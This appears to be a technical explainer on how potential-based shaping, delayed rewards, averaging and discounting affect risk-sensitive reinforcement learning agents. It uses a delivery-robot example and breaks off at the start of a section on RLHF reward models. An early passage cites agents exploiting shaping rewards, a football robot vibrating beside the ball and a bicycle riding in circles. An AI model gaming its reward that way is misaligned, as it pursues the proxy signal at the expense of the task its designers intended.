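# How reward shaping, reward timing and discounting change the behaviour of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning agents

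## Which changes to rewards are harmless when an agent maximises expected return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At every step, the agent observes its situation and chooses an action, the environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. The agent tries to collect as much total reward as possible over a whole episode. Since the results of actions are usually uncertain, it needs a rule for comparing gambles, and the standard rule is to compare their average total reward. An agent that follows this rule is risk-neutral, so it values a coin toss between 0 and 10 exactly as much as a sure 5.

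Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces expected return with a criterion that also accounts for how widely outcomes vary or how bad the worst ones are. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) surveys the main criteria, including variance penalties, exponential utility and conditional value-at-risk.

Designers may add hints to the reward to speed up learning, replace noisy rewards with their averages, delay rewards until the end of an episode, or choose a discount factor for convenience. Theorems guarantee that many of these changes leave a risk-neutral agent's optimal policies unchanged. These theorems are about expected return, so whether each one also holds for a risk-sensitive agent depends on what its proof uses.

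### Decision processes and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run of a policy through the process is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, each multiplied by the discount factor raised to its time step:

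G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The example used throughout is a delivery robot at a depot that can take the road or ford a river. Neither choice earns anything at step 0. The road always leads to the customer's gate, where the robot earns 10 at step 1. The ford leads to the far bank with probability 0.8, where the robot earns 20 at step 1, and into the mud with probability 0.2, where it earns nothing. The episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the road returns 9 for certain and the ford returns either 18 or 0, with an average of 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, so a risk-neutral robot fords the river.

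For an agent that maximises expected return, a change to the reward is harmless in the strong sense if it keeps all policies in the same order of expected return. It is harmless in a weaker sense if the best policy stays the best, even if the order of the others changes. The difference matters in practice because learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

### Potential-based shaping

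Many tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent exploring at random hardly ever receives one, and so has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for apparent progress. A carelessly designed shaping reward can teach unintended behaviour. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for heading towards a goal and rode in circles.

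Klassen (2016), in slides on the theorem that deals with this problem, gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. There is no discounting, each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back then earn a total of −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat the pair forever, so its return eventually exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

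The remedy is to charge as much for losing ground as the supplement pays for gaining it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward of every transition from s to s' the term

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's path, a move forward gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back gives −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back gives a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

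Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a supplement of this form does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. The intermediate potentials cancel along a trajectory, so the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state. In the delivery problem, let Φ be 5 at the depot, 10 at the gate and on the far bank, and 0 in the mud and at the end of the episode. The rewards on the road are then 4 at step 0 and 0 at step 1, for a return of 4. On the ford they are 4 and then 10 if the crossing succeeds, for a return of 13, and −5 and then 0 if it fails, for a return of −5. All three returns are exactly 5 lower than they were without the supplement.

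Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that it lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting states, which no policy can influence. This requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, since otherwise a leftover term depends on where the agent finishes. It also requires either that γ is below 1 or that every policy eventually reaches the end.

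A good potential can make learning much faster. If Φ(s) equals the best expected return attainable from s, the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero everywhere, and the agent can choose the right action from the immediate rewards. Nobody knows that function in advance, but a rough estimate is often good enough. Klassen describes a grid world from the original experiments in which each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. The number of moves still needed was estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was minus this estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell reported that potentials built in this way substantially reduced learning time.

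Their paper also proves a converse. If a supplement is not potential-based, then in some environment it leads the agent to a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward. A designer who does not know the environment therefore cannot assume that such a supplement is harmless, but readers sometimes take the result to show more than this. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof assumes complete transition dynamics, and that Jenner and colleagues (2022) obtained a similar converse from weaker assumptions.

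Within a given environment, some supplements that don't come from a potential also leave the optimal policy unchanged. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such supplements exist in any non-trivial environment. In the delivery problem, for example, an extra reward of 1 on the far bank raises one return and leaves the others unchanged, so it cannot come from a potential, but the ford remains the better choice.

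### Paying later with compensation

Suppose that the customer pays for the ford at the moment of crossing instead of one step later. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 18 at step 0 contributes as much to the return as a payment of 20 at step 1, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. More generally, a payment r at step t contributes γᵗr. If the designer moves it k steps later and divides it by γᵏ, it still contributes γᵗ⁺ᵏ × r/γᵏ = γᵗr. At γ = 0.9, a payment of 1 that is delayed by ten steps has to rise to about 2.87 to contribute the same amount.

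The calculation involves no probabilities, so it holds for every individual run in which the delayed reward arrives. If an episode can end before then, the agent can lose that reward, and the two schemes are no longer equivalent. The state must also record the pending reward, because the reward at step t + k now depends on what happened k steps earlier.

When the state records the outstanding sum, deferring a reward is a special case of potential-based shaping in which the potential Φ is minus that sum. With Φ = −20 on the far bank and 0 elsewhere, the agent earns 18 + 0.9 × (−20) = 0 for the crossing and 0 − (−20) = 20 for the next step.

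### Averaging over next states

With the reward still given at the crossing, the robot receives 18 when it lands on the far bank and 0 when it lands in the mud. Replacing both amounts with their probability-weighted average, 14.4, does not change the expected return of the ford.

Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution, where S' is the random next state, for any change to the rewards that preserves the average reward over next states for every state and action. Complete averaging is one example. Giving a reward of 20 on the far bank and −8 in the mud is another, since 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 8 is also 14.4, although this increases the spread of possible rewards. They prove that these are exactly the changes that preserve a policy's Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Policies' expected returns follow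 from these values, so their ranking by expected return stays the same.

Replacing a random reward with its expectation is harmless to a risk-neutral agent, so textbook authors do it without comment. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) define the reward as a function R(s, a) of state and action, and add that where rewards are random, R(s, a) is their expectation. A model of the ford in this notation would contain the expected reward, 14.4, but not the possible rewards, 18 and 0. Skalse and colleagues describe the same invariance for random rewards and leave its consequences for risk-sensitive agents to future work.

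Unlike shaping, averaging is only guaranteed to be harmless under the transition probabilities used to compute the average. If a flood lowers the chance of a successful crossing to one half, the ford's average reward falls to 9 under the original scheme, no better than the road, but stays at 14.4 under the averaged scheme. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever two sets of transition probabilities differ, a redistribution that is harmless under the first can produce any average reward under the second.

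Their paper lists several other transformations. Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward, and hence every return, by the same positive constant, so the order of policies stays the same. Masking lets the rewards of a chosen set of transitions vary freely, which is harmless when no run from a starting state can include them. Optimality-preserving transformations, such as the extra payment of 1 on the far bank, are the widest class that keeps the set of optimal policies unchanged, though they may reorder all the other policies.

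A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps zero rewards at zero and keeps individual rewards in order of size, but it can still change which action the agent chooses. For example, cutting the payment on the far bank from 20 to 11 leaves it the largest of the three, but the expected return of the ford drops to 0.8 × 9.9 = 7.92, and the robot switches to the road.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

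A discount factor of 0.9 may represent a preference for early rewards, or a 10% chance that the episode ends after each step, whatever the state and whatever the agent has done. In the second case, the agent receives every reward undiscounted, but step t takes place only with probability 0.9ᵗ. A reward r at that step therefore contributes 0.9ᵗr to the expected total, the same as under discounting. If nothing else ends the episode, it lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps on average.

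In the delivery problem, the road now gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, an average of 9. The ford gives 20 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, an average of 14.4. These averages equal the discounted expected values, although no run of this version returns 9 or 18. The equivalence holds only if the chance of ending is the same everywhere. If fording were more likely to end the episode than driving, a single discount factor could not represent both.

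### Changing the discount factor itself

All four changes hold γ fixed, either as a discount or as a chance of continuing. Changing γ can reverse the agent's choice of policy, even if the agent only maximises expected return. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and one policy succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.9 while another succeeds at step 2 with probability 0.6. Their expected returns are 0.9γ¹⁰ and 0.6γ². The slower policy has the higher expected return at γ = 0.99 (0.81 against 0.59) but the lower one at γ = 0.9 (0.31 against 0.49). The two are equal when γ⁸ = 2/3, or γ ≈ 0.951. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of case to argue for discount factors close to 1, since lower ones may favour a shorter but less successful policy.

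Such reversals stop once the discount factor is close enough to 1. In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every process with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that maximises expected discounted return for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof that the ranking of policies stops changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The expected return of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or crosses zero only finitely often. There are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there are finitely many crossings in total, and the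 ranking of these policies stays the same above the last one. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, by the same reasoning, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 fall into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal. They derive an upper bound on it for processes whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The bound depends on the process because no single discount factor is close enough to 1 for all problems. For example, if the slower policy above needed 100 steps instead of 10, the discount factor at which the optimal policy switches would rise from 0.951 to about 0.996.

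### Criteria that take account of risk

A risk-sensitive agent uses the same returns and probabilities as an agent that maximises expected return, but summarises them differently. The ford returns 18 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while the road always returns 9. Each agent chooses the ford if it values the ford at more than 9 and the road if it values the ford at less than 9.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the ford's outcomes all end in the mud, so the ford's CVaR is 0 and the agent takes the road. At α = 0.5, the worst half consists of the mud, with probability 0.2, and successful crossings, with probability 0.3, so the ford's CVaR is (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 18)/0.5 = 10.8 and the agent takes the ford. At α = 1, the CVaR is the ordinary mean, 14.4.

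Exponential utility is the criterion that maximises the expected value of −exp(−βG), where the risk coefficient β is above 0 and larger values mean more caution. With β = 0.2 the ford scores −0.222 and the road −0.165, so the agent takes the road. These scores are hard to interpret, and the entropic risk measure, or ERM, converts them into units of reward:

ERM = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)].

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For the ford, it is 7.53, which is less than 9.

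A mean-variance criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance of the ford's return is 0.8 × 0.2 × 18² = 51.84, so with a multiplier of 0.1 the criterion gives 14.4 − 5.18 = 9.22. Prashanth and Fu, who write in terms of costs, use a series expansion to relate this criterion to the exponential one. For rewards, ERM equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance, plus terms that vanish faster than β as β approaches 0. A multiplier of 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.2, where the approximation is poor enough to reverse the decision. An agent using the approximate value of 9.22 would choose the ford, but the exact value is 7.53, which makes the road the better choice. At β = 0.01 the approximate and exact values are 14.14 and 14.13.

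Much of what follows depends on two properties of these risk measures. The first is translation invariance, which means that adding a constant c to every outcome adds exactly c to the risk measure. CVaR, ERM and the mean-variance criterion all have this property. For example, subtracting 5 from both of the ford's returns lowers the ERM from 7.53 to 2.53. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return lacks this property. It values the ford at (0.8 × √18)² = 11.52, but if every outcome rises by 7, it values the result at 20.51 instead of 18.52, because it is less averse to the same gamble when its returns are higher.

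Positive homogeneity is the corresponding property for scale, meaning that multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the measure by the same constant. CVaR has this property and ERM does not. Doubling the ford's returns to 36 and 0 raises the ERM at β = 0.2 only from 7.53 to 8.03. It lowers the mean-variance figure from 9.22 to 8.06, although the doubled gamble never returns less than the original. Scaling all rewards by a positive constant therefore affects an agent using ERM or mean-variance like a change in its caution, while a risk-neutral agent's behaviour stays the same.

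An agent can apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode (a static criterion), or at every step, to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state (a nested criterion). The two are the same for the plain average, because an average of averages is the overall average. They are also the same for CVaR and ERM on the delivery problem, but only because it has only one random event. In longer problems they are generally different objectives.

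Under static criteria, the best action may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected in the run, which the environment's state may not include. The augmented state is the environment's state together with the reward accumulated so far.

### Equal on every trajectory and equal on average

The table gives the return of each possible run of the delivery problem under the original rewards and under the four changes. In the last row, the payments are undiscounted and the episode may end after step 0.

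| Reward scheme | Road | Ford, far bank | Ford, mud | Expected advantage of the ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Potential-based shaping | 4 | 13 | −5 | 5.4 |
| Ford payment moved to the crossing | 9 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Crossing payment averaged | 9 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Chance of ending in place of discounting | 10 or 0 | 20 or 0 | 0 | 5.4 |

Only the last column matters for a risk-neutral agent. The earlier columns separate the changes into two kinds. Two reward schemes are equal on every trajectory if their returns differ by the same constant, possibly zero, on every possible trajectory. They are equal on average if their expected returns differ by the same constant for every policy, even if the difference varies between trajectories. Schemes that are equal on every trajectory are also equal on average, but the converse is false.

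For the first relation, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions on the same process give returns that differ by one constant on every possible run if and only if potential-based shaping connects them, with the same potential at every starting state. The rewards may also differ on transitions that no run can reach. If the robot might start at either of two depots with potentials of 5 and 1, shaping lowers returns by 5 from the first depot and by 1 from the second, so the difference is constant only on average.

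Skalse and colleagues also observe that neither invariance contains the other, because redistribution preserves Q-values but not the returns of whole episodes, while some shaping preserves those returns but not Q-values. Shaping from a common starting potential and deferral with compensation both rest on an identity that holds in every run, so for any policy the distribution of returns keeps its shape and shifts by at most a constant. Averaging over next states and treating γ as the probability of continuing rest only on the linearity of expectation (the mean of a sum is the sum of the means), so they preserve the mean return, but the distribution around it can change completely.

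## Does potential-based shaping survive a risk-sensitive objective?

Potential-based shaping survives under most of the static risk criteria that researchers use, provided that every episode starts in the same state and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Shaping then changes the return of every episode by the same amount, so policies keep their ranking under CVaR, value-at-risk, ERM, exponential utility and mean-variance criteria. The ranking may change under square-root, logarithmic and quadratic utilities, or when the criterion is the probability of reaching a target.

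### The telescoping sum

Take a run of n steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where rₜ is the original reward for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Shaping adds γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to that reward, so the shaped return is

G' = [r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[rₙ₋₁ + γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The original rewards, with their discounts, add up to the original return G. Collecting them at the front and multiplying out the rest gives

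G' = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁). Every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way, which leaves

G' = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) give this derivation in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. They credit the identity for episodes that end to Grześ (2017), who removed the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) by setting the potential to zero at the last step. Episodes can differ in length, and the potential can depend on the time or on earlier events, as long as the amount subtracted on leaving a state matches the amount added on entering it. If episodes never end, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. With potentials of at most 100 and γ = 0.9, it is below 0.003 after 100 steps.

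The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), is the same in every run if all runs start in the same state. Many tasks meet this condition, including the circuit-layout problem in *PhysEDA* (2026), where every run begins with an empty layout. In that problem, however, the potential of the finished layout also remains in the return.

When both conditions hold, G' = G − Φ(s₀) on every run of any policy, including one whose actions depend on the whole history.

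### Criteria that keep their ranking

If the risk measure is translation-invariant, this common shift in returns lowers every policy's score by Φ(s₀), so the order of policies stays the same. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) lists the expectation, the worst case, value-at-risk, CVaR and ERM among the measures with this property.

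Value-at-risk at level α is the highest return among the worst fraction α of outcomes. Adding c to every return adds c to the value-at-risk.

CVaR is the average of the outcomes below that edge, so it moves by c as well. The formula that optimisation methods use leads to the same result. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, write CVaR as the largest value, over all numbers η, of

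η − (1/α) E[max(η − G, 0)].

If every return rises by c, raising η by c leaves the second term as it was and adds c to the first.

Under exponential utility, adding c to every return multiplies every policy's score by exp(−βc), because exp(−β(G + c)) = exp(−βc) × exp(−βG). This factor is positive, so the order of policies stays the same. ERM takes a logarithm, which turns the factor into a shift of c. The factor can still be too large for single-precision arithmetic. With β = 0.2 and a starting potential of 500, c is −500 and the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. ERM avoids this problem if the program computes the logarithm carefully.

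Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) inherits the property from ERM. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines EVaR, for a level λ between 0 and 1, as the largest value of ERM + (log λ)/θ over all risk coefficients θ above 0. The second term does not depend on the returns, so a shift in ERM shifts EVaR by the same amount.

Adding a constant c to every return doesn't change how mean-variance criteria rank policies. The mean moves by c, and the variance stays the same because each return is still the same distance from the mean. The shift can change the ranking under a ratio such as the mean divided by the standard deviation. A policy with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 has a higher ratio than one with mean 20 and standard deviation 5 (5 against 4), but a lower one if every return falls by 5 (2.5 against 3).

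The table applies several criteria to the delivery robot, again with a potential of 5 at the depot, which lowers every return by 5. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Criterion | Road | Ford | Road, shaped | Ford, shaped | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | −5 | Road both times |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 9 | 10.8 | 4 | 5.8 | Ford both times |
| ERM, β = 0.2 | 9 | 7.53 | 4 | 2.53 | Road both times |
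| Exponential utility, β = 0.2 | −0.165 | −0.222 | −0.449 | −0.603 | Road both times |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 9 | 9.22 | 4 | 4.22 | Ford both times |
| Probability of a return above 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Road, then ford |
| Minus expected squared distance from 15 | −36 | −52.2 | −121 | −83.2 | Road, then ford |

Shaping can change which policies satisfy a fixed limit on risk. Buffet and colleagues describe problems in which the agent maximises expected return while keeping a risk measure within such a limit. If the robot must achieve a CVaR of at least 10 at α = 0.5, the ford qualifies with 10.8. Shaping lowers its CVaR to 5.8, so it no longer qualifies unless the designer also lowers the limit by 5. A limit on the variance needs no adjustment.

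The other is automatic rescaling. Some training systems divide rewards by an estimate of their spread, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists this reward normalisation among the features of modern pipelines under which optimality guarantees must still hold. Shaping changes the spread of the individual rewards, so it can change the divisor. An agent using ERM is sensitive to the scale of its rewards, which *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) gives as one reason to prefer EVaR. If the divisor doubled, the robot using ERM at β = 0.2 would value the road at 4.5 and the ford at 5.51, and would switch to the ford. The rescaling would cause the switch, since the shaping terms cancel at any scale.

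### Where the claim of failure comes from

*Distributional Reward Shaping* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee) states that policy invariance holds for every utility it considers when the potential is an ordinary function of the state. It also reports that invariance does not hold in general for agents with nonlinear utilities, but its counterexamples use random potentials. The paper assumes translation invariance throughout, and its examples include the entropic measure and a form of CVaR.

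Their result covers a slightly different agent, which chooses in each state the action whose remaining return has the highest utility. This rule need not maximise the utility of the whole episode. Muni and colleagues cite a proof by Lim and Malik (2022) that learning methods of this type can miss the optimum of both the static and the nested criterion. Shaping still doesn't change this agent's choices, because it lowers the remaining return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s).

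### Criteria with a built-in zero point

Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its return and can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. The sure option scores √4 = 2 and the gamble scores (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so the agent takes the sure 4. If the starting state has a potential of −16, shaping raises every return by 16. The sure option becomes 20, which scores 4.47, and the gamble becomes an even chance of 16 or 25, which scores (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, so the agent now gambles. It prefers the gamble whenever shaping raises returns by more than 6.125.

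The gamble's two outcomes differ by 9 in both cases, but the square-root curve is much straighter between 16 and 25 than between 0 and 9. Economists measure the local risk aversion of a utility function u by −u''(x)/u'(x). This ratio is 1/(2x) for the square root and 1/x for the logarithm, so an agent with either utility becomes less cautious as its returns move further above zero. For exponential utility, the ratio is β everywhere.

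Such criteria have a zero point, a level of return with a special meaning, and shaping moves the returns relative to it. A positive starting potential can make the criterion undefined. In the delivery problem, it lowers the return in the mud to −5, which has no real square root.

An agent with logarithmic utility ranks gambles by their geometric mean. It prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 1 or 9, which has a geometric mean of 3. If every return rises by 5, the agent prefers the gamble, because an even chance of 6 or 14 has a geometric mean of 9.17, which is higher than the sure 9.

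For the last two criteria in the table, the special level is a target. The road always returns 9, which is above a target of 8. After shaping, it always returns 4, which is below the target. The squared-distance criterion is a quadratic utility with its peak at 15. It measures distance from 15, whereas the variance measures distance from the mean, so shaping changes the distances.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) treat several such criteria as expected utilities of the return plus an adjustable starting amount. In one example, an agent earns 1 for each apple and tries to bring its total as close to zero as possible. It collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. A potential of −1 in the starting state would have the same effect as raising the starting amount by 1, so an agent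 that starts at −3 would collect two apples instead of three.

The apple agent changes its behaviour even though nothing in its task is random, because its utility falls once the total passes zero. With an increasing utility such as the square root, adding the same amount to every total cannot change the order of sure outcomes, so preferences reverse only when the agent compares gambles.

Under an expected-utility criterion, shifting every return by c leaves all preferences between gambles unchanged only if u(x + c) equals a positive multiple of u(x) plus a constant. Linear and exponential functions are the only continuous increasing utilities that satisfy this for every c. The restriction does not apply to CVaR or the mean-variance criterion, because they are not expected utilities of the return.

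### Accumulated reward during an episode

Even when shaping preserves the final ranking, it changes the total reward the agent has accumulated part-way through a run. Because the shaping terms telescope, the shaped total at step t equals the original total plus γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀). For example, when the robot reaches the far bank, its original total is 0 and its shaped total is 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4.

This matters for an agent that maximises the CVaR of the whole return, since its best action can depend on the running total. Suppose an undiscounted game has two steps. A coin toss gives a reward of 0 or 10, and both results lead to the same state. The agent then chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 12. At α = 0.5, always taking the sure 4 gives a CVaR of 4, and always gambling gives 5. The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 4 after a 10. Its returns are 0 and 12 with probability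 1/4 each and 14 with probability 1/2, so its CVaR is 6. After a 0, both of the gamble's outcomes fall in the worst half of returns, so only their average matters. After a 10, a failed gamble would bring a return of 10 into the worst half.

If the middle state has a potential of 8 and the start and end states have potentials of 0, the coin toss gives a reward of 8 or 18, the sure option gives −4, and the gamble gives −8 or 4. Every complete run has the same return as before. But an agent that still takes the sure option whenever its running total is at least 5 will never gamble, because its total after the coin toss is now always at least 8. Its CVaR drops from 6 to 4. Raising the threshold from 5 to 13 restores the original behaviour.

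Ávila Pires and colleagues record accumulated reward in a quantity they call the stock. It starts at a chosen value c₀, and at every step the agent adds the new reward and divides by γ:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ)/γ.

If the agent trains on shaped rewards and starts with a stock of c₀ + Φ(s₀), its stock at every later step is cₜ + Φ(sₜ). When the shaped reward is added to this stock, the two copies of Φ(sₜ) cancel, and dividing by γ leaves cₜ₊₁ + Φ(sₜ₊₁). Each pair of state and original stock therefore corresponds to one pair of state and shaped stock, so any policy for one version translates into a policy for the other. Methods that search for the best starting stock for CVaR, as Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011, make the adjustment automatically, because the best starting stock shifts by Φ(s₀).

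An agent makes errors when it mixes original and shaped rewards, for instance by updating its stock with the original rewards but planning with the shaped ones. In the coin game, suppose the agent starts with a stock of −12 and minimises the expected amount by which its final total falls short of zero. After a reward of 10, its stock is −2. Under the shaped rewards for the last step, the sure option appears to leave it 6 short and the gamble 5 short on average, so it gambles. It also gambles after a reward of 0, and its CVaR falls to 5.

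Muni and colleagues use a similar cancellation. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent finds out only at the end how far it has fallen short of a target, which slows learning. Muni and colleagues instead reward it at every step by the amount that step reduces the shortfall. These rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one. No policy can affect the initial shortfall, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

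### Risk measured on single rewards

The shaping terms cancel when the rewards of a run are summed, so the cancellation protects only criteria that depend on that sum. Some researchers instead measure risk on single rewards. *Burning RED* (2024) uses the CVaR of the long-run per-step reward for agents that run indefinitely. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) discusses a discounted counterpart, the CVaR of the reward at a randomly drawn time, where later times are less likely.

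Shaping can reverse an agent's choice under these criteria. Suppose the robot can either stay at the depot and earn 4 per step, or shuttle between the depot and the gate, earning 0 on the way out and 10 on the way back. Shuttling has the higher average, 5 per step, but the CVaR of its reward per step at α = 0.5 is 0, so a robot that maximises this measure stays at the depot. With no discounting, a potential of 5 at the gate and 0 at the depot changes both shuttle rewards to 5 and leaves the reward for staying at 4. The averages don't change, but the CVaR of shuttling rises to 5, so the robot now chooses to shuttle.

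## When does potential-based shaping change what a risk-averse agent does?

Shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an n-step episode, so it can change a risk-averse agent's choices if episodes begin in different states or the final potential is not zero. A random potential can also change them, because the intermediate terms may no longer cancel. Varying start states and independent random potentials do not affect the choices of an agent that maximises expected return, but a nonzero final potential can.

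### Random start states

Suppose an undiscounted episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the agent chooses between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12. In B, it has no choice and receives 20. The agent maximises the CVaR of its return at α = 0.5, taken over all episodes.

Runs from B always return more than runs from A, so the worst half consists of the runs from A. The CVaR is 5 if the agent takes the sure amount and 6 if it gambles, so it gambles. It behaves like a risk-neutral agent in A, because the CVaR depends only on the average return within the worst half.

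Now let the potential be 0 in A, 17 in B and 0 at the end of the episode. Runs from B then return 3. If the agent takes the sure 5 in A, the worst half consists of runs from B, and the CVaR is 3. If it gambles, a quarter of all runs are lost gambles, which return 0. These and an equal number of runs from B make up the worst half, so the CVaR is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The agent therefore takes the sure 5, even though gambling has an expected return 0.5 higher both before shaping (13 against 12.5) and after it (4.5 against 4).

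| Potential of B | Return from B | CVaR with the sure 5 | CVaR with the gamble | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 6 | Gamble |
| 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 | Gamble |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 17 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | Sure 5 |
| 25 | −5 | −5 | −5 | Either |

In the last row, the worst half of the runs all come from B whatever the agent does in A, so both actions score the same under the criterion.

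Even the ideal potential for an agent that maximises expected return falls in the harmful range. It equals the best expected return attainable from each state, which is 6 in A and 20 in B, and the difference of 14 is large enough to switch the choice to the sure 5. A well-informed potential evens out the differences between good and bad starts, and the original choice depended on those differences.

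In the same example, shaping also reverses the choice under a mean-variance criterion with a multiplier of 0.04 on the variance. Before shaping, the gamble scores 10.32 and the sure 5 scores 10.25. After shaping, the gamble scores 3.69 and the sure 5 scores 3.96. Gambling raises the average return from A. Before shaping, this brings it closer to the 20 from B, which offsets part of the gamble's own variance. After shaping, runs from B return 3, so a higher average from A widens the gap and adds to the variance.

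Exponential utility is more robust. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, an agent's score on the shaped rewards is

−Σ μ(s) exp(βΦ(s)) E[exp(−βG) | start in s].

Shaping multiplies each start state's contribution by a positive number, exp(βΦ(s)). These weights cannot change which behaviour is best if the agent can choose its behaviour separately for each start state. At β = 0.2, the gamble in A has a certainty equivalent of 3.03, so the agent takes the sure 5. Giving B a potential of 17 multiplies its contribution by about 30, but the agent still takes the sure 5 in A.

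This argument also covers runs that start in different states and later reach the same one. Under exponential utility, the reward already collected only multiplies the score by another positive number, so it does not affect the best action. With discounting, the policy must be able to depend on the time step. Shaping is then harmless in the weaker sense that the best policies stay the best, but the ranking of the others may change.

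Shaping can change even the best policy if the agent must use one plan for all starts. Suppose the agent cannot see where it starts and must choose between two plans. The first returns 10 from A and 4 from B, and the second returns 4 from A and 9 from B. At β = 0.2, their ERMs are 6.15 and 5.90, so the agent picks the first. A potential of 10 in B and 0 in A changes the ERMs to −2.73 and 0.90, so the agent picks the second, although the first plan's expected return is still 0.5 higher. A similar trade-off arises when a neural network has too little capacity to behave optimally from every start.

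### Prompts as start states

Language models are a case where starts vary by design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to write answers that people prefer. The prompt is the start state, and the answer is the episode. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x, to these comparisons. The standard statistical model, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

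1/(1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

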